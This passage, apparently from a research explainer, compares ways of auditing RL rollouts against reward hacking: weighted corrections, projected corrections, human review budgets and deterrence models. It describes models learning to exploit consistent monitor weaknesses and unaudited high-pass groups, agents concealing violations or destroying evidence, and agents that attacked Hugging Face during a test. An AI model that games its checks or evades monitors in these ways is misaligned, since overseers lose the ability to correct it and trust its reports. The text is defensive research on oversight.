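Low-pass-first auditing skips groups with many passes, so it doesn't imitate a full audit. A team could instead audit rollouts at random and divide each reward correction by the probability of an audit, which is Horvitz-Thompson weighting. In Countdown-Code, with a 28% audit probability, a caught hack would get a reward of 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or −5.94. The average reward across caught and uncaught hacks would be the intended −0.8.

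This method works only without the division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one hack. Its reward of −5.94 greatly increases the standard deviation, so its advantage is −2.42, close to what a smaller penalty would give. It also lowers the average, which leaves the three uncaught hacks with positive advantages of 0.59 each. In the one run, late hacking was 19% with the division and 0.8% without it.

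Another version applies the weights after GRPO calculates the advantages. It computes how a full audit of a group would change the advantages, then divides that change by the group's audit probability. The table compares both methods with low-pass-first auditing in Countdown-Code.

| Correction | Hacks in the last ten steps | Accuracy on new problems, compared with low-pass-first |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted rewards, single rollouts at random | below 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
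| Weighted advantages, groups at random | 0.35% to 2.2% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
| Weighted advantages, more checks in low-pass groups (one seed) | 0.27% | 1.2 points lower |
| No weights, every accepted rollout checked | 0.12% in one seed | from 2.1 points higher to 2.2 points lower |

Both random methods reduced hacking, but the models learned to solve fewer problems. On average, these methods make the same correction as the full audit in the last row, which reduced accuracy little or not at all. The loss must therefore come from the noise in individual updates and the way the audits were spread. At a 28% audit probability, the correction is multiplied by 3.6 in the audited groups and is not applied to the rest. Li and colleagues could not identify which part of the noise caused the loss. Some answers were cut off at the length limit, but letting the model finish them hardly changed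 the accuracy gap.

On LeetCode, weighted advantages led to about the same accuracy on new problems as low-pass-first audits. This is only weak evidence that the noise was harmless, because accuracy on new problems barely changed even when half the rollouts were hacks.

The weighted-advantage method comes from an October 2026 blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, *Audit the group, not the patch*. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman studied how precisely an audit can estimate the training signal from a fixed set of software-engineering attempts, and did not train a model. Sakib's team recommends concentrating audits on groups with *more* passes, because this reduces the variance of the estimate. This conflicts with the low-pass-first rule partly because the team wants a precise estimate of the full-audit update, whereas the rule is meant to push training as strongly as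 possible against hacks.

But reducing variance can favour low-pass groups instead. In the third row of the table, the audit probabilities that Li and colleagues chose to reduce variance fell as the number of passes rose. In a group whose passes are all hacks, a full audit with the reflected penalty changes the advantages by the same total amount (measured by the sum of squares) whether there is one hack or seven. Auditing the group with one hack takes one review instead of seven, so it reduces variance more per review. High-pass groups would be the better choice if hacks were much more common in them. Nobody seems to have trained a model with Sakib and colleagues' allocation, so for training the evidence favours low-pass groups.

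### The projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues leave the verifier's reward unchanged and add a separate correction to each update. The verifier accepts a response with probability p = g + h, where g is the probability of a correct response and h is the probability of a hack. Moving the model's parameters in the direction −∇h lowers h fastest, but it can also lower g, because hacks and correct answers to a task may have a lot in common.

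The *projected audit correction* therefore removes the part of ∇h that points along ∇p, the direction in which acceptance grows. The remaining vector, v, is at right angles to ∇p, so adding −λv to the update (where λ sets the strength) has no immediate effect on acceptance. Since g = p − h, any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses. Hacks become less likely if

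λ‖v‖² > ∇h · ∇p,

which means that the correction outweighs the push that hacks get from the ordinary reward (Theorem 5.1). If the correction stays strong enough throughout a period of training, the hack share shrinks exponentially toward a ceiling, and a stronger correction lowers that ceiling.

The theorem assumes correct labels, exact gradients, and audits that cover every hack the model produces. In practice, the team can estimate ∇h from random audits with Horvitz-Thompson weighting, but a single noisy batch can still produce an update in the wrong direction.

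Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the verifier. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with five seeds.

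| Accepted responses audited | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% |
| All | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, so the reward did not reveal that nearly all of them were wrong. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses worked almost as well as auditing all of them. However, this task has one simple hack, and any audited example of it shows the model what to avoid.

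The correction did badly in Countdown-Code. When Li and colleagues applied the original version while training all of a model's parameters, the model collapsed within one step. They then adapted the projection to their optimiser, which rescales every update, and hacking rose to 65% with a 28% audit rate, compared with 15% without the projection. Each result comes from one seed, and the original guarantees don't cover the adapted version. Still, the results suggest a practical weakness, because the ordinary update keeps rewarding hacks and the projection limits how directly the correction can oppose that reward.

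### Human reviewers in place of test suites

The models in these experiments had between half a billion and four billion parameters, and the strong verifiers were reliable and easy to run. Li and colleagues chose their budgets for the experiment and could have checked everything. They also didn't test whether hacking returns after the 40 steps.

Hacks were also about 90 times as common as in the running example. Early random-order audits in LeetCode found a hack in about 45% of checks, compared with the example's hack share of 0.5%. At 0.5%, most groups with a single pass contain an honest success on a hard task, so reading them would mostly confirm correct answers.

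The team can combine pass counts with its warning signal by multiplying the chance that a rollout is a hack by the advantage it would get. If the flag works equally well at every pass count, a flagged rollout in a group with seven passes scores 0.06 × 0.35, or 0.021. An unflagged lone pass scores 0.0021 × 2.47, or 0.005. The flag therefore matters more than the pass count, and pass counts are best used to decide which flagged rollouts to read first. A more accurate signal would save many reviews. In one Countdown-Code run, a rule that used the true labels to choose groups matched the low-pass-first rule with 648 checks instead of 1,403.

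If understanding the task takes an auditor more than about 2.2 times as long as reading one rollout, auditing a group with two hacks yields more correction per hour of human time than auditing a group with one.

The main obstacle is the amount of human review required. The 20% audit rate that worked in LeetCode would mean 20,000 reviews in the example's week, or 3,333 hours at ten minutes each. Human review would slow even a small experiment. Low-pass-first audits in LeetCode used about 34 checks per step, which would take one person nearly six hours, while the whole 40-step run took about two hours of computing.

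With 600 reviews, the team would catch at most about 36 of the 500 hacks, even if it read only flagged rollouts, so at least about 93% would still earn full reward. False reports would also penalise rollouts that contain no hack, so each report needs a second review before it affects the reward.

For these reasons, the team should normally use a confirmed hack to repair the verifier instead of penalising that one rollout. A repair can reach the coverage that worked in the experiments, which is more than 600 reviews can provide.

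### How training finds the gaps in an audit

A model can learn to avoid an audit without knowing that the audit exists. Suppose the team reviews 360 flagged and 240 unflagged rollouts, and gives each caught hack a reward of −20 instead of 1. A flagged hack has a 7.2% chance of review, so its average reward is 0.928 × 1 + 0.072 × (−20), or −0.51. An unflagged hack has a 0.25% chance, so its average reward is 0.95, almost as much as an honest answer gets. Training will make flagged hacks less common and continue to reinforce unflagged ones. Reviewers may then find far fewer hacks even if the total number doesn't fall sharply.

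Dividing each correction by the audit probability removes this difference. To give every hack an average reward of −1, the team would set the reward to about −27 for a caught flagged hack and −791 for a caught unflagged one. But a single −791 could dominate an update, an extreme form of the noise that reduced accuracy in Countdown-Code.

The low-pass-first rule also has a gap, because it rarely or never checks groups with many passes. In the LeetCode runs where caught hacks only lost their reward, the share of hacks that were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. This doesn't prove that the model learned the rule, because hacks count as passes, so any spread of hacking moves groups into the high-pass range. With the reflected penalty, hacking collapsed before it could spread to high-pass groups.

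Mistakes by the auditor can leave similar gaps. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports ten-seed experiments that penalised the model whenever a monitor reported a hack. Simulated monitors with random errors and accuracies of 70% and 90% suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. The real monitors had consistent weaknesses, which the model learned to exploit. More frequent or heavier penalties suppressed hacking better but also more often taught the model to evade the monitor. *hacktrace* (2026) describes this process as a feedback loop, because training on a monitor's verdicts changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect.

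No study here tested human reviewers in this role, but the same reasoning applies to them. More reviews or a larger penalty can make up for random misses. But no penalty affects a kind of hack that reviewers never recognise, so training will favour that kind.

The team therefore needs some audits whose results never enter training. If reviewers find fewer hacks after their verdicts have shaped the reward, the model may have stopped hacking or may have moved to hacks they can't see. A separate random sample, checked by other people or by running the code on new inputs, can help show which happened. It also gives a valid estimate of the hack share, which low-pass-first audits can't do because they never select many of the rollouts.

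### When rare audits deter

Economists have studied a similar problem in law enforcement since Gary Becker's work in 1968: an inspector can check only a few cases, but a large enough penalty may make misconduct a bad bet anyway. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the idea to a model that solves tasks and an auditor that decides whether to check its work. Good behaviour pays better if

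audit probability × (reward for good behaviour − reward when caught) > gain from misbehaviour.

Suppose an accepted answer gets a reward of 1, a rejected one gets 0, and the model can't solve the task honestly. A hack that the verifier accepts gains the model 1. With an audit probability of 0.6%, the reward for a caught hack would have to be below about −166 to make hacking worse on average than an honest attempt.

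Agarwal and colleagues point out that when auditing deters misbehaviour, it weakens the case for more auditing. If finding a hack is worth 200 times the cost of a review and false reports carry no penalty, random reviews are no longer worthwhile once the share of hacks falls below 0.5%. If the auditor then stops checking, misbehaviour becomes worthwhile again. At the balance point in their model, doubling the penalty halves auditing and leaves the rate of misbehaviour unchanged. That balance isn't generally stable, so they adjust the rewards of both sides during training. In programming experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, this cut hallucinated solutions by up to 52%. A company that judges its audit team by the number of hacks found could make the same mistake as the auditor in the model and cut the team when its audits are working.

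Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse an agent that understands the rules and may try to hide what it did. They prove that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

- evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it;
- the agent can't learn before acting whether an audit will follow;
- the penalty can go beyond the loss of the task's reward.

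A team can meet the condition about timing by drawing the sample after the rollouts are finished. This also avoids giving the model a cue that it is under review, which matters because adding one line about a benchmark greatly reduced hacking by Fable 5.2. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits in addition to those triggered by warnings, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Gans and Holden show that if an agent can learn the draw in advance at some cost, the audit probability has a minimum that a larger penalty can't lower.

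The condition about penalties is harder to meet in GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage in a group of eight at or above −2.47, however large the penalty. A lone hack that escapes review has an advantage of +2.47, so the team would have to audit more than half of such hacks to make the average negative. Without the division, a severe penalty keeps its full size, but the model learns from it only when reviewers catch a hack. In the example, 600 random reviews would catch three hacks a week. Rare audits are therefore better suited to an agent that can reason about a penalty than to one that has to receive it in training to learn from it.

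If an agent gains more from a violation than it loses by destroying the evidence, no audit probability or penalty will deter every type of agent. The alternatives are to keep better records, make violations harder to hide, and reduce what agents gain from them. Stronger auditing can also lower the proportion of remaining violations that auditors detect, because the agents that still commit them have more reason to hide them. A lower find rate could therefore mean that agents are hacking less, hiding it better, or both.

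Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The evidence of the main violation survived the tampering attempts that investigators observed. But the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, and the grader was fixed in advance, which made the grader worth investigating. Most of the tasks they discussed were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. On such a task, stopping earned no credit and being caught added no penalty, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than giving up. Giving some credit for stopping, or for correctly reporting that a task can't be done, reduces the gain from a hack without requiring more reviews.
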